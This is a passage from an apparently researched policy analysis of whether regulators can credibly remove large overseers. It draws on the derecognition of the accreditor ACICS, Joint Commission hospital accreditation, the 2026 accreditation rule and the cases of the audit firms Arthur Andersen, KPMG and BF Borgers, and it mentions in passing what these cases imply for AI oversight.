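In January 2021, the staff reported 12 failures under seven criteria. The advisory committee recommended removal in March, and a senior official ordered it on June 2. ACICS appealed again, which suspended the order. A year later, the advocacy group Student Defense (2022) complained about the suspension. ACICS continued to accredit colleges until Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejected the appeal on August 19, 2022. Marten wrote that ACICS had failed the criterion on competent representatives since 2016, and that this alone was enough to end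 its recognition.

ACICS contested its removal throughout. When the staff's findings came out, ACICS (2021) told its member colleges that it had made significant reforms over five years. Career Education Review's *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education* describes its appeal, in which ACICS argued that procedural defects and politics had corrupted the process since 2016. After the final decision, ACICS (2022) maintained that it was in "substantial compliance" with any reasonable reading of the criteria and that student outcomes at its colleges had been improving.

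The complaint about procedure had merit in 2016. Political hostility is a weaker explanation for the second removal, because all four inquiries began under DeVos, who had restored ACICS.

ACICS decided not to sue a second time. In September 2022, it announced that it would dissolve and planned to close by March 1, 2024, according to BestColleges' *College Accreditor ACICS to Shut Down*.

### How big was ACICS?

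Published figures for ACICS's size vary a great deal, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | Number | Students | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 243 | not given | Colleges that would need a new accreditor |
| 2016 | 237 | 361,000 | Colleges, as the department later counted them |
| December 2016 | about 900 | about 600,000 | Every separate location, including branches |
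| December 2016 | 269 | 527,000 | Main campuses with access to aid through ACICS, including some that had closed |
| June 2018 | 85 | just under 111,000 | Colleges that had found no new accreditor |
| August 2022 | 27 | 3,800 or nearly 5,000 | Colleges, as the department counted them |
| September 2022 | 44 | not given | All remaining colleges, including those without federal aid |

The largest counts of colleges include branch campuses. A branch needs an accreditor's approval but not a separate full review, so The Century Foundation preferred the department's count of 243. Even that count is higher than the number of separate businesses, because several colleges often had the same owner.

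The 269 figure comes from the Center for American Progress' *What's Up With ACICS Colleges?*, which Miller wrote in 2017 from department records. It includes 52 colleges, with 159,000 students, that had already closed, announced they would close, or lost federal aid for other reasons. Without them, 217 colleges and about 368,000 students remain. That is close to the department's 237 colleges and 361,000 students, so the 52 probably account for most of the difference between the two counts.

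Between 2016 and August 2022, ACICS lost 210 of its 237 colleges and about 99 percent of its students. The student loss is about the same with either of the two figures the department gave for August 2022. That figure is 3,800 in Higher Ed Dive and Ferguson (2022), and nearly 5,000 in the department's press release, as published by India Education Diary under the title *U.S. Department of Education Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS*.

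### Where the colleges went

In July 2018, the Center for American Progress published the most detailed count of what happened to colleges after the first removal. It used department databases, records requests and the websites of colleges and accreditors to trace each college up to the June 12 deadline. It found that 111 had a new accreditor, 61 had closed and 85 had found no other accreditor. Those 85 had received $772 million in federal aid in a year.

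These numbers are approximate, since they add up to 257, not 269, and the same article at one point gives 99 as the number of colleges without a new agency. According to the think tank's data, 72 of the 85 colleges had reached the last stage of another accreditor's review and were still waiting for approval. Some of these would probably have passed given a few more months. The think tank, which had campaigned against ACICS, nevertheless presented the 85 as colleges that could not meet anyone else's standards.

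Education Corporation of America owned the largest group among the 85, with 45 percent of their students. The Accrediting Council for Continuing Education and Training (ACCET) had already turned down one of its brands, Virginia College, after finding that 31 of its 33 campuses missed the minimum standards for graduation or job placement. The company replied that the review had covered fewer than half of its campuses and that it had only two weeks to respond. Some campuses of another brand, Brightwood, had moved to ACICS years earlier, after two other accreditors penalized them for poor student results. Ball wants his scheme to discourage this kind of shopping for a lenient overseer.

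The four accreditors that received the most applications treated them very differently.

| Accreditor | Applications | Approved by June 2018 | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accrediting Bureau of Health Education Schools (ABHES) | 34 | 31 | 91% |
| Council on Occupational Education | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC) | about 92 | 48 | 52% |
| ACCET | 44 | 3 | 7% |

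The last column shouldn't be read as a ranking of strictness, because the accreditors had different kinds of applicants. ABHES specializes in health education, while ACCET's applicants included two large chains, so its view of one company could decide the outcome for many colleges. Still, ACCET's figure is striking because the accreditor was strict despite a workload that might have led it to approve colleges too easily. In 2017, Miller had worried that ACCET would be overwhelmed, since 135 campuses were applying to it and it oversaw only 103 at the time. Its president publicly asked for a later deadline for colleges that had done everything properly.

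The count also gives a rough estimate of how fast other accreditors could take on colleges. If 111 colleges found a new accreditor in 18 months, the other accreditors took on about six a month. At that rate, placing all 237 would have taken more than three years, twice the time the law allowed. The true maximum rate may have been a little higher, since some colleges closed or failed on their merits, not because accreditors lacked capacity. It may also have been lower, because at least ten of the colleges that moved had applied elsewhere before King's decision.

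### Which closures did derecognition cause?

Derecognizing ACICS clearly didn't cause all 61 closures. Many of the colleges were in trouble before King's decision. ITT had already shut, and Globe University and the Minnesota School of Business had lost their federal aid after a court found that they had committed fraud. These are among the 52 colleges that Miller had set apart in 2017. At that time, only eight colleges, with 7,500 students, had closed since King's decision, and Miller was not sure that derecognition had caused even those closures.

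No published list shows how many of the 52 are also among the 61. If most of them are, derecognition can explain only a small share of the closures before June 2018. Higher Ed Dive also warned that some of the closures were unrelated to ACICS.

That doesn't prove that the removal did almost no harm, because it never ran its full course. DeVos lifted the deadline about ten weeks before it would have taken effect. The Center for American Progress thought that the 85 colleges with no other accreditor to turn to would probably have closed if they had lost federal aid. Lifting the deadline spared them for the time being, so the largest harm from removing a big accreditor in one step has not been observed.

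By 2022, 118 of the original 269 colleges had closed or lost federal aid, almost twice the number of closures in 2018. ACICS had its recognition for most of that time, so derecognition can't have been the direct cause. Some of these colleges may have been too weak to survive under any accreditor. In September 2022, soon after the final removal, Stratford University, which ACICS accredited, announced that it would close at the end of the month, according to the headlines in CHEA's *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion and Accreditation*. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two events were connected.

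### Did the colleges end up under better oversight?

Moving clients to a new overseer helps the public only if the new one is stricter or the clients improve. The best available evidence on this comes from Third Way, a left-leaning think tank that wants tougher accreditation. In *On to the Next*, Robinson and Klebs looked up the 2018 list of 269 colleges in the department's 2022 accreditation data and could verify that 131 were still operating. ACCSC accredited 52 of these, ABHES accredited 28, and 22 were still searching for a new accreditor.

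They then examined how students fared at the 52 colleges that had gone to ACCSC. Their measure compares what a typical student pays out of pocket with how much more that student later earns than a typical high school graduate in the same state. Of the 41 colleges with enough data, nearly 60 percent showed no financial return. Median earnings were $32,047 a year. In a 2021 Third Way analysis, only a little over a quarter of ACCSC's colleges had shown no return, so the colleges that came from ACICS did considerably worse than those ACCSC already accredited.

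Robinson and Klebs describe ACCSC as another accreditor with a troubled history and suggest that it may become the new home for weak colleges. Their numbers partly support this, since ACCSC accepted many colleges whose students gained little. But by June 2018 it had approved only about half of its applicants. The study has no figures for the same colleges before they moved, so it can't show whether ACCSC made them better or worse. Its earnings measure compares students with high school graduates in their own state, but doesn't otherwise adjust for who enrolls or for the local job market, both of which affect earnings.

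Nearly all of the colleges that moved to ACCSC did so while the first removal was in force. The 269 were ACICS's colleges in December 2016, though Robinson and Klebs treat them as its colleges when it was restored in 2018. ACCSC had already approved 48 of them by June 2018, and it had 52 in 2022.

### What size did and did not do for ACICS

In 2016, the Department of Education expected that removing an accreditor as large as ACICS would cause serious disruption, but it removed ACICS anyway. The illustration with 40 clients suggested that a large overseer is at real risk of removal when its failures are very bad and its clients can keep their status while they move to another overseer. Both conditions held for ACICS. Rival accreditors also had room for some of its colleges, but not all.

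ACICS won a reprieve while it was large. It lost its recognition permanently only after nearly nine in ten of its colleges had gone, leaving it with 27 colleges and a few thousand students. A skeptic can argue that the managers of another large accreditor might conclude from this that they could hold out for years.

This gets the order of events partly wrong. The department had already removed ACICS in 2016, before it shrank. ACICS was small in 2022 largely because that decision sent its colleges looking for other accreditors, and figures from ACCSC suggest that few came back after DeVos restored it.

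The official reasons for the reversal also had nothing to do with size. Walton objected to unread evidence, and he would have done so however few colleges ACICS accredited. DeVos had more freedom in November 2018, when she chose to give ACICS another year, but she justified that by finding it largely compliant. The public record doesn't show whether she was also influenced by the 111,000 students at colleges with no new accreditor, though they would have given any secretary a reason to hesitate.

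The department took more than a year to decide ACICS's last appeal, even though at most 5,000 students were affected. This also suggests that procedure slowed the removal more than ACICS's size did.

Whatever caused the delay, it weakened the threat. The final decision to remove ACICS came more than six years after staff first recommended it and almost eight years after Corinthian last appeared on the honor roll. An accreditor deciding how much to spend on careful inspections will give less weight to a loss that may be six years away and that a court or a new administration could undo.

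On the other hand, ACICS lost most of its business long before the end, even though the department reversed the first removal. Its colleges did not wait to see whether that removal would hold up in court. By the time ACICS regained recognition in April 2018, many of them had already moved to other accreditors or closed. By the following year, its finances looked shaky enough for the department to open an inquiry into them.

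## How often are accreditors removed, and does size protect them?

ACICS is the only college accreditor that the US Department of Education is known to have removed against its will. The Center for American Progress called its first removal, in 2016, "unprecedented." *Q&A*, Third Way's guide to accreditation (Rounds, 2025), names ACICS as the most recent accreditor to lose recognition. The department doesn't appear to publish a complete count, so there may be older or smaller cases that neither source mentions.

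Accreditors with especially severe findings sometimes withdraw before an official decides their case, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Department's Recognition for Accrediting Agencies* (August 2022). The document doesn't give a number, so these cases are missing from the record.

The department recognized only 62 accreditors in 2019, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Unwatched Watchdogs*. Of these, 37 could give colleges access to federal student aid, and 14 accounted for 99 percent of that aid. In 2025, Rounds counted 60 accreditors, 24 for whole colleges and 36 for particular programs.

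When an accreditor fails some of the department's criteria, the department most often asks for a report within a year showing that it now complies, and most accreditors manage this. In one typical batch of decisions, reproduced in India Education Diary's *U.S. Department of Education Announces Recognition Status of Nine Accrediting Agencies*, five of the nine accreditors received another five years of recognition and the others had 12 months to fix their problems. ACICS had complained of the same pattern, with only one exception in 70 cases.

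The department can also impose a partial sanction, such as a ban on accrediting new colleges. In 2019, the Center for American Progress found that the department had rarely, if ever, done so.

### Is size the reason?

ACICS oversaw many colleges, but it was much smaller than the largest accreditors. Based on Miller's figures, its colleges received roughly $3.7 billion a year in federal aid. The largest accreditor, the Higher Learning Commission, oversaw 941 colleges in 2019, four times as many as ACICS had in 2016, and those colleges received more than $33 billion a year.

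The department would need much more resolve to remove the Higher Learning Commission, which accredits 941 colleges. ACICS's colleges found new accreditors at a rate of about six a month. At that rate, the commission's colleges would need 13 years, but the law allows them 18 months. Other large accreditors could probably work faster than the ones that took in ACICS's colleges, but they would have to accept 52 colleges a month to finish in time.

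The department has removed so few accreditors of any size that the survival of the large ones is little evidence that size protects them. Of the 14 main accreditors of whole colleges, only three failed any criterion in their latest review, which happens about every five years. If the department removed one in 70 noncompliant accreditors regardless of size, it would remove one of these 14 about once every 117 years.

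Partial sanctions are a better test, because some of them disrupt nobody. In 2016, the advisory committee was troubled that the American Bar Association had not acted against law schools whose graduates often failed the bar exam. It recommended barring the association from approving new programs for at least a year. The senior official rejected that recommendation, and the association only had to supply staff resumes and other missing documents. The ban would not have harmed existing law schools, so fear of disrupting them can't easily explain the decision.

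Weak evidence probably explains more. Department staff mostly check whether an accreditor has a standard and can document using it, rather than whether the standard keeps out bad colleges. The law forbids the secretary of education from setting criteria for student achievement. One of the three noncompliant accreditors failed because it had not submitted resumes for its appeals board. It sent them, then failed again because it had not provided a roster and resumes for its 77 trustees.

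Accreditors also choose much of the evidence themselves. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General (2018) found in *U.S. Department of Education's Recognition and Oversight of Accrediting Agencies* that an accreditor could submit files on as few as two colleges, no matter how many it oversaw. In 2016, one accreditor with 388 colleges sent two examples, while another with 375 sent 16.

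This practice gives large accreditors an advantage besides the disruption that removing them would cause. The National Association of Schools of Dance controls access to federal aid for two colleges, so two files could cover both, but for the accreditor with 388 colleges, two files cover about half a percent. In the deterrence condition, size can therefore lower *d*, the chance that the authority discovers careless work, before anyone has to decide whether to revoke.

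In March 2018, the department's accreditation office had only a director, six analysts and one support worker, and each analyst was responsible for about ten accreditors. Between reviews, the office acted only if a complaint, lawsuit, news story or tip drew its attention. The Office of Inspector General warned that some accreditors might go up to five years without oversight.

Due process also discourages removal, but it protects small accreditors as much as large ones. The secretary has no deadline for deciding an appeal, and the accreditor keeps its recognition in the meantime. The department lost in court to ACICS over evidence its staff thought they didn't have time to review, according to a later Office of Inspector General report. An office with six analysts might well prefer to avoid another such lawsuit.

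Some direct evidence suggests that officials worry about disruption. In 2026, the department told a committee negotiating new accreditation rules that withdrawing recognition from a monopoly "can throw industries into chaos." The department had a reason to stress the danger, because it was arguing for more competition among accreditors. Its point was also more about monopoly than size. A college can move only to an accreditor whose recognized scope covers its programs, so a small accreditor in a narrow field may be as hard to replace as a large one.

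With only one known removal, no statistical test could separate these explanations. The department's poor evidence and thin staffing fit the record best, because they also explain its leniency when a sanction would have disrupted nobody. Size would matter most if the department had strong evidence against one of the largest accreditors, which doesn't seem to have happened.

### The accreditor that only Congress could remove

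The evidence was much stronger in the case of hospitals, but the authority had no legal power to act on it. Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers older people, pays only hospitals that meet its safety requirements. Most hospitals qualify through an inspection by the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit. In 2002, it accredited 4,211 hospitals, 82 percent of those in Medicare.

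The Joint Commission's authority over hospitals was written into law, so the agency that runs Medicare could not restrict or remove it, even if the agency found serious problems. Other accreditors needed the agency's approval, and it could put them on probation or remove them.

State inspectors rechecked a sample of 500 hospitals within 60 days of their Joint Commission inspections. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, analyzed the results in *Medicare* (2004). The state inspectors found serious deficiencies, such as inadequate nursing or infection control, in 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of those, or 78 percent.

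The Medicare agency summarized such results as a "rate of disparity," the number of deficient hospitals an accreditor missed divided by the number rechecked. If the rate reached 20 percent, the agency would normally open a review of the accreditor. It could then impose up to a year of probation, and remove the accreditor if the rate had not fallen by the end of that period. The Joint Commission's rate was above 20 percent three years in a row.

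| Fiscal year | Hospitals rechecked | Hospitals with serious deficiencies | Hospitals the Joint Commission missed | Rate of disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 184 | 61 | 49 | 27% |
| 2001 | 204 | 61 | 49 | 24% |
| 2002 | 112 | 35 | 25 | 22% |

The agency could only report this to Congress and try to persuade the Joint Commission to improve. In 2002, the agency recommended requiring hospitals that assess their own fire safety to use qualified people, such as fire marshals or architects. The Joint Commission replied that its more general requirement was good enough.

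The Joint Commission argued that some of the gap came from the timing of the two inspections and from differences in how states interpreted the rules. The agency had already allowed for timing when it compared the findings. The complaint about interpretation is fairer, since California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their inspections, while Louisiana found none. The deficiencies also amounted to only about 2 percent of the requirements the states checked, and GAO cautioned that the sample didn't represent all of the Joint Commission's hospitals.

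The 20 percent limit was a poor test because an accreditor's rate depends on how many hospitals in the sample have serious deficiencies. If 14 of 79 did and the accreditor missed every one, its rate would be 18 percent and it would pass. An AI law that made revocation automatic above some error rate could have the same flaw.

Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status in 2008, which gave the agency the same powers over it as over other accreditors. The Joint Commission had told GAO it did not object to such a change. But the agency's ability to detect failures did not improve. It had cut its rechecks from 5 percent of the Joint Commission's hospitals to about 1 percent, and it later told GAO it lacked the money to restore them.

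Before 2008, the chance of revocation, *q*, was zero by law, so the case can't show whether officials would have spared the Joint Commission because of its size. They would have had good reason to hesitate, because on the 2002 figures, state inspectors and other accreditors would have had to take on between four and five times as many hospitals as they already covered. The law also ruled out probation, which would have been a more realistic threat.

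### A rule meant to make removal easier

In October 2026, the Department of Education finalized a rule that it expects will make accreditors easier to remove. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that the department made "no substantive changes" to its August draft. The rule takes effect on July 1, 2027.

The rule makes it easier for new accreditors to enter the market. They used to need at least two years of activity before they could seek recognition, but they can now qualify in other ways, such as by adopting standards and procedures and receiving one application from a college or program. New entrants have been rare and often narrowly specialized. Those recognized since 2001 include accreditors for midwifery and massage therapy (Federal Register, 2026). The U.S. Department of Education has also awarded nearly $15 million in grants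 to support emerging accreditors and help colleges obtain or change accreditation.

The new rule also makes it easier for a college to change accreditors or use more than one, and it removes the remaining geographic limits on which accreditor a college can choose. Under the procedures the department described in 2022, a college had to show reasonable cause for a change and get the department's approval before it applied to another accreditor.

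The U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026) defends the rule with an argument close to the theory of credible threats. The department says that where only one accreditor serves a sector, the disruption from removing it makes it harder to withdraw recognition, but "if competition exists, any hesitation to derecognize agencies disappears."

ACICS's colleges had several other accreditors to choose from, but many still had no accreditor to move to as the deadline approached. The limit is how many colleges the other accreditors can take on, and a new accreditor with a single application would add very little capacity at first.

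Making it easier to have two accreditors may help more. A college that loses its main accreditor can avoid the queue by asking the department to accept its second one, if that one is recognized for student aid. But the college must pay for and satisfy both accreditors, so many will probably not bother.

Critics worry that colleges will use their new freedom to find lenient accreditors. *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) reports that dozens of higher education groups argued that the rule could lower the bar for new accreditors. When the department loosened the rules in 2019, it assumed in its own budget analysis that colleges with weaker results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies."

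The department now denies that competition will cause a "race to the bottom," arguing that every accreditor must still meet the recognition criteria. It also expects accreditors to compete by giving the public better information, perhaps with ratings instead of a pass or fail. It cites a theoretical paper in which a monopoly certifier reveals little and competing certifiers reveal more, and a study in which hygiene grades improved restaurants.

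Neither is very close to college accreditation. County inspectors graded the restaurants, so that study shows the value of information but not the value of competition between inspectors. And a college that mainly wants access to student aid may care more about passing than about informing students of its quality.

The U.S. Department of Education says that so few colleges changed accreditors after 2019 that the effect of switching can't be measured. This suggests that the earlier reform did not lead many colleges to switch to lenient accreditors, but it also leaves the benefits of competition unproven.

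The rule includes some protection against colleges shopping for a lenient accreditor. Accreditors must re-examine a college penalized by another authority in more circumstances than before, and the department promises to review more closely the accreditors that control the most federal aid. How well this works will depend on the department's reviews. In 2018 the Office of Inspector General concluded that those reviews gave no reasonable assurance that the department recognized only accreditors meeting the criteria. If the reviews stay that weak, easier switching could lower standards without making accreditors any more likely to be removed.

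### A credible threat aimed at the wrong conduct

A government that can easily remove an overseer can also do it for political reasons. In a 2023 campaign speech, Donald Trump pledged to reclaim universities from what he called the radical left and proposed a tool that the new rule helps to deliver, according to *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (Turner, 2026). In April 2025, as president, he ordered the secretary of education to monitor, suspend or terminate accreditors that require colleges to take part in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) initiatives.

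The new rule bars accreditors from enforcing DEI requirements that the administration considers illegal. It also requires them to consider how colleges handle academic freedom and intellectual diversity. Their own decisions must be neutral on viewpoint and ideology, unless the accreditor has a religious mission.

The administration argues that it is removing politics from accreditation. It says accreditors neglected student achievement while pressing colleges to adopt discriminatory practices and interfering with states' authority over public universities. Nicholas Kent, the department's chief higher education official, said that accreditors had acted as "a cartel to protect their interests." The American Council of Trustees and Alumni also wants broad reform. Its statement on the draft, *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations* (Beltramini, 2026), calls accreditation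 a "closed loop."

Opponents expect the rule to have the opposite effect. Mike Gavin of the Alliance for Higher Education, a nonprofit that opposes government overreach, told Blake that the administration would "weaponize" it to control colleges. EdTrust, an education advocacy group, argues in *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED's Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark* (Ha, 2026) that the rule would weaken accountability and expand political influence. The department answered more than 7,000 comments in just over a month, a speed that didn't reassure critics.

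Opinion on the accreditation rule doesn't divide neatly by party or cause. FIRE, a free speech group, thinks the rule strengthens campus speech protections in some places and could cause problems in others (*The good, the bad, and the vague*, 2026). NAICU, the private colleges' association, called the negotiated text a substantial improvement on the department's first proposal (*Significant Changes Would Reshape Accreditation*). Negus (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation*, sympathizes with the conservative reforms but warns that they "risk setting dangerous precedents" if a later Democratic administration responds in kind.

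Rounds reports that after the 2025 order, one major accreditor of whole colleges paused its DEI requirements, the American Psychological Association revoked its own, and others told colleges they would not be penalized for ignoring theirs. The department had not removed any accreditor for having such requirements. Accreditors may also have feared lawsuits or pressure from states, but their response suggests that they took the threat of removal seriously.

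A credible threat to revoke recognition makes accreditors more careful only if careless ones are more likely to lose it. An accreditor that expects to lose recognition over DEI will change its DEI standards, but it has no new reason to inspect colleges more thoroughly. It may even have less reason, if it believes that good inspections won't protect it from a hostile administration.

Slow procedures offer some protection against this. Rounds points out that a president can't just "fire" an accreditor, because the department must first complete every stage of review and appeal. The secretary also can't add criteria that the law doesn't require. Similar procedures kept ACICS operating for years after the department first tried to remove it, so a reform that speeds up justified removals could speed up political ones too. But procedures protect only accreditors that are willing to fight, and several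 changed their standards before the department opened a case against them.

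## What do regulators do when only a few overseers exist?

US authorities have brought down one very large audit firm, spared another and barred a much smaller one. Company auditing therefore shows more about the effect of size than college accreditation, where only one accreditor is known to have been removed.

A US company that sells shares to the public must hire an independent auditor to check its financial statements every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can bar an auditor from this work. Under a 2002 law, auditors must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects them and can revoke their registration. As in most plans for AI oversight, the company chooses and pays its auditor.

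Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, dominate the audit market. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that in 2002 they audited more than 78 percent of US public companies, and that these clients made 99 percent of all public companies' sales. Between 2002 and 2006, their share of companies with less than $100 million in revenue fell from 44 to 22 percent, but their share of those with more than $1 billion stayed at 98 percent, according to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). In August, Hood (2026) reported in *Audit* that the Big Four still collect most of the money that companies spend on audits.

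### The firm that prosecutors destroyed

In 2001, Arthur Andersen was one of what were then the Big Five accounting firms. It was the fourth-largest in the country, with more than $9 billion in revenue worldwide. Late that year its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed. On March 7, 2002, a federal grand jury indicted Andersen for destroying evidence that investigators needed. The firm was then auditing about 2,400 US public companies.

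A jury convicted Andersen in June. SEC rules automatically suspend an accountant convicted of a felony, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. According to Rediff (2005), the conviction forced the firm to surrender its license, and some 28,000 workers had to find other jobs.

Andersen's suspension was mandatory once a jury established the fact that triggered it, so no licensing authority had to decide whether the firm was too big to decertify. This is roughly the arrangement most likely to make a mandatory rule work. But such a rule moves the difficult choice earlier, to prosecutors, who can decline to bring the charge.

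Andersen's clients started leaving before the verdict. GAO traced 1,085 that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002, or about 72 a month, compared with about six a month for ACICS's colleges. The count begins five months before the indictment, so it includes some ordinary departures. It also covers fewer than half of Andersen's clients, so the true rate could well have been higher.

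One reason for the speed is that rival firms hired many of Andersen's partners and staff, in some cities almost a whole office at once, so many companies kept working with people who already knew their accounts. An overseer's employees can still work for its rivals after it closes, and they are a large part of the market's capacity to absorb its clients.

Most clients went to the remaining four firms, and the largest had little alternative.

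| Client's total assets | Clients traced | Moved to a Big Four firm |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | 86 | 99% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 97% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 96% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 92% |
| Less than $100 million | 381 | 71% |

Only one client with more than $5 billion in assets, the telecommunications company Global Crossing, chose a smaller firm. The 147 clients that left the top tier went to 52 different firms.

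Chaney and Philipich, in *Shredded Reputation* (2002), found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell by about 2 percent, relative to the market, in the three days after the firm admitted shredding documents. Nelson, Price and Rountree argued in 2008 that other news in those days, particularly in industries where Andersen had many clients, could explain the fall. Even if the admission did cause it, the fall measures lost trust in Andersen's past audits, not the cost of finding a new auditor.

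GAO found that audit fees were rising by 2003, but it couldn't separate the effect of losing Andersen from that of the new rules and extra work that followed the scandals. It also found no evidence that competition had suffered by then. The clearest lasting effect was a loss of choice. Independence rules stop a firm from auditing a company to which it sells certain other services, so a large company often had fewer than four candidates. The choice was even narrower in some industries, such as petroleum, where PwC and EY together audited 95 percent of listed companies' assets.

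GAO thought it unlikely that smaller firms would fill the gap. The Big Four averaged more than five times as many professional staff below partner level as the next three firms. In a simulation GAO commissioned of mergers among smaller firms, the merged firms won only 11 percent of the market, even with strong efficiency gains.

In May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. ACICS regained its recognition after a judge found fault with the government's procedure, but Andersen had almost no business left to recover. A mistaken removal is practically irreversible when clients can leave this quickly.

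### Why KPMG survived

Three months after that ruling, KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing in what the government called the largest criminal tax case it had ever filed. The firm had designed and sold tax shelters that generated at least $11 billion in fake losses for wealthy clients and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in taxes, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005).

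The Justice Department charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to defer prosecution until the end of 2006. KPMG had to pay $456 million, close two parts of its tax business and accept an outside monitor for three years. Prosecutors also charged nine people, seven of them former KPMG partners. KPMG complied, and in January 2007 prosecutors had the charge against the firm dismissed, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported.

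A popular explanation for why prosecutors did not indict KPMG is that the government could not risk losing another large auditor. CorpWatch's *KPMG Partners Lucked Out* gives the boldest version, claiming that prosecutors "didn't dare" to bring an indictment because that alone would have destroyed the firm and left too few large auditors.

Some of the evidence supports this. Before the settlement, The Irish Times' *KPMG at risk of prosecution* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department was debating whether to risk putting one of the four remaining firms out of business. According to notes described in ABA Journal's *Posturing Shown in KPMG Notes*, KPMG's defense lawyer Robert Bennett told the deputy attorney general that an indictment would begin a "death spiral" and disrupt both KPMG's clients and the national economy. A defense lawyer would say this in any case, but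 Andersen's collapse made the warning hard to dismiss.

Attorney General Gonzales (2005) gave a broader official explanation in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, saying that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He mentioned a general duty to "safeguard the competitive environment" but did not say that four auditors would become three.

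KPMG had also tried to earn leniency. The Los Angeles Times' *Charges Weighed in KPMG Tax Case* reports that the firm had handed over documents, pressured dozens of tax executives to resign and capped what it would pay toward their legal fees. A judge later ruled that prosecutors had coerced KPMG into cutting off those fees, so the threat to indict was partly responsible for its cooperation. KPMG would have had little reason to go so far if it had believed that prosecutors would never indict it.

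Companies in much less concentrated industries received similar deals. The CFO's *Too big to fall?* lists Bristol-Myers Squibb, Monsanto and America Online among them. When GAO (2009) interviewed prosecutors in 13 Justice Department offices, all said they considered a company's cooperation, its efforts to fix the problem and the harm to innocent people. A prosecutor following those principles could have spared KPMG even if there had been ten large audit firms.

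Perhaps the most important difference from Andersen is that KPMG's crime arose in its tax practice, not its audits. Nicolaisen (2005) stressed in *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement* that the case concerned past tax services. The audit regulator, PCAOB, said in *Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG* that it remained confident in the firm's ability to audit public companies well, so destroying KPMG would have removed an auditor that its regulator considered competent.

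Fear of having only three firms probably influenced the decision, given the internal debate. But the available evidence can't show that KPMG would otherwise have faced trial.

The settlement may still have been large enough to deter. KPMG gave up $128 million in fees from the shelters as part of the $456 million. A firm that expected to pay $456 million for every $128 million it collected would lose money on average if its chance of being punished were above 28 percent. The break-even point was actually lower, because the fees were not pure profit and KPMG also lost two lines of business. But some of the partners who had earned the fees had left by 2005 and did not necessarily bear the cost.

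### A smaller auditor, removed overnight

On May 3, 2024, the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from auditing public companies. According to the SEC (2024), the firm's defective audits and reviews went into more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Its staff copied paperwork from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner paid $14 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

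BF Borgers was the second-biggest auditor of companies whose shares trade outside the main exchanges, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024). The SEC counted 369 clients whose filings had relied on the firm's work over two and a half years. The NZ Herald reported that the firm still had more than 170 US public companies as clients when it was banned, though it had only 50 staff, ten of them certified public accountants.

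The ban took effect without a grace period, which makes sense given the earlier illustration. A grace period helped there because bad oversight was less harmful than none, but clients who spend longer with an auditor that invents its audits gain only the appearance of oversight.

BF Borgers' clients had to find a new auditor and, if the firm resigned or was dismissed, notify the SEC within four business days. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) set out what they had to redo. The new auditor had to audit every year presented in a new annual report, typically more than one, including years BF Borgers had already audited, and review every quarter shown in new quarterly reports. Clients did not necessarily have to amend old reports, but those waiting for approval to sell new shares had to replace BF Borgers' work first.

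Many of BF Borgers' clients had a quarterly report due less than two weeks after the SEC banned the firm, and the ordinary rules allowed only five extra days. The SEC dealt with other auditors' capacity to take on these clients only after it had removed the firm. On May 20, it extended the five days to 30 for companies that had given notice in time, partly because "there is a finite number of qualified replacement accountants" (SEC, 2024).

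BF Borgers's former clients hired new auditors fairly quickly. Keohane (2024) reported in *Auditor changes roundup* that the firm lost 149 clients in the quarter that ended in June, and that its former clients accounted for 125 of the new audit engagements in that quarter. That is roughly 60 a month after the ban, not far below the rate for Andersen's clients. Forty-seven firms took on at least one former client, and the two that took on the most gained 14 each. Many other clients were still looking for an auditor.

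Clients could still have problems after signing with a new auditor. *BF Borgers* (2024), written in the first days after the ban, predicted that many companies would file late and that some would have to correct their accounts. Keohane's figures cover only the first eight weeks, which is too early to know how many did. A small audit firm that takes on 14 clients in that time, each with past years to re-audit, may also struggle to check them properly.

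BF Borgers was easier to replace than Andersen because its clients were mostly small, and hundreds of firms audit small companies. In 2006, 434 US accounting firms audited at least one public company, and firms outside the Big Four served almost 80 percent of the smallest ones. How hard an overseer is to replace depends more on its share of the clients that only a few rivals can handle than on its share of all clients. The same may be true in AI, where few evaluators can test the most advanced models.

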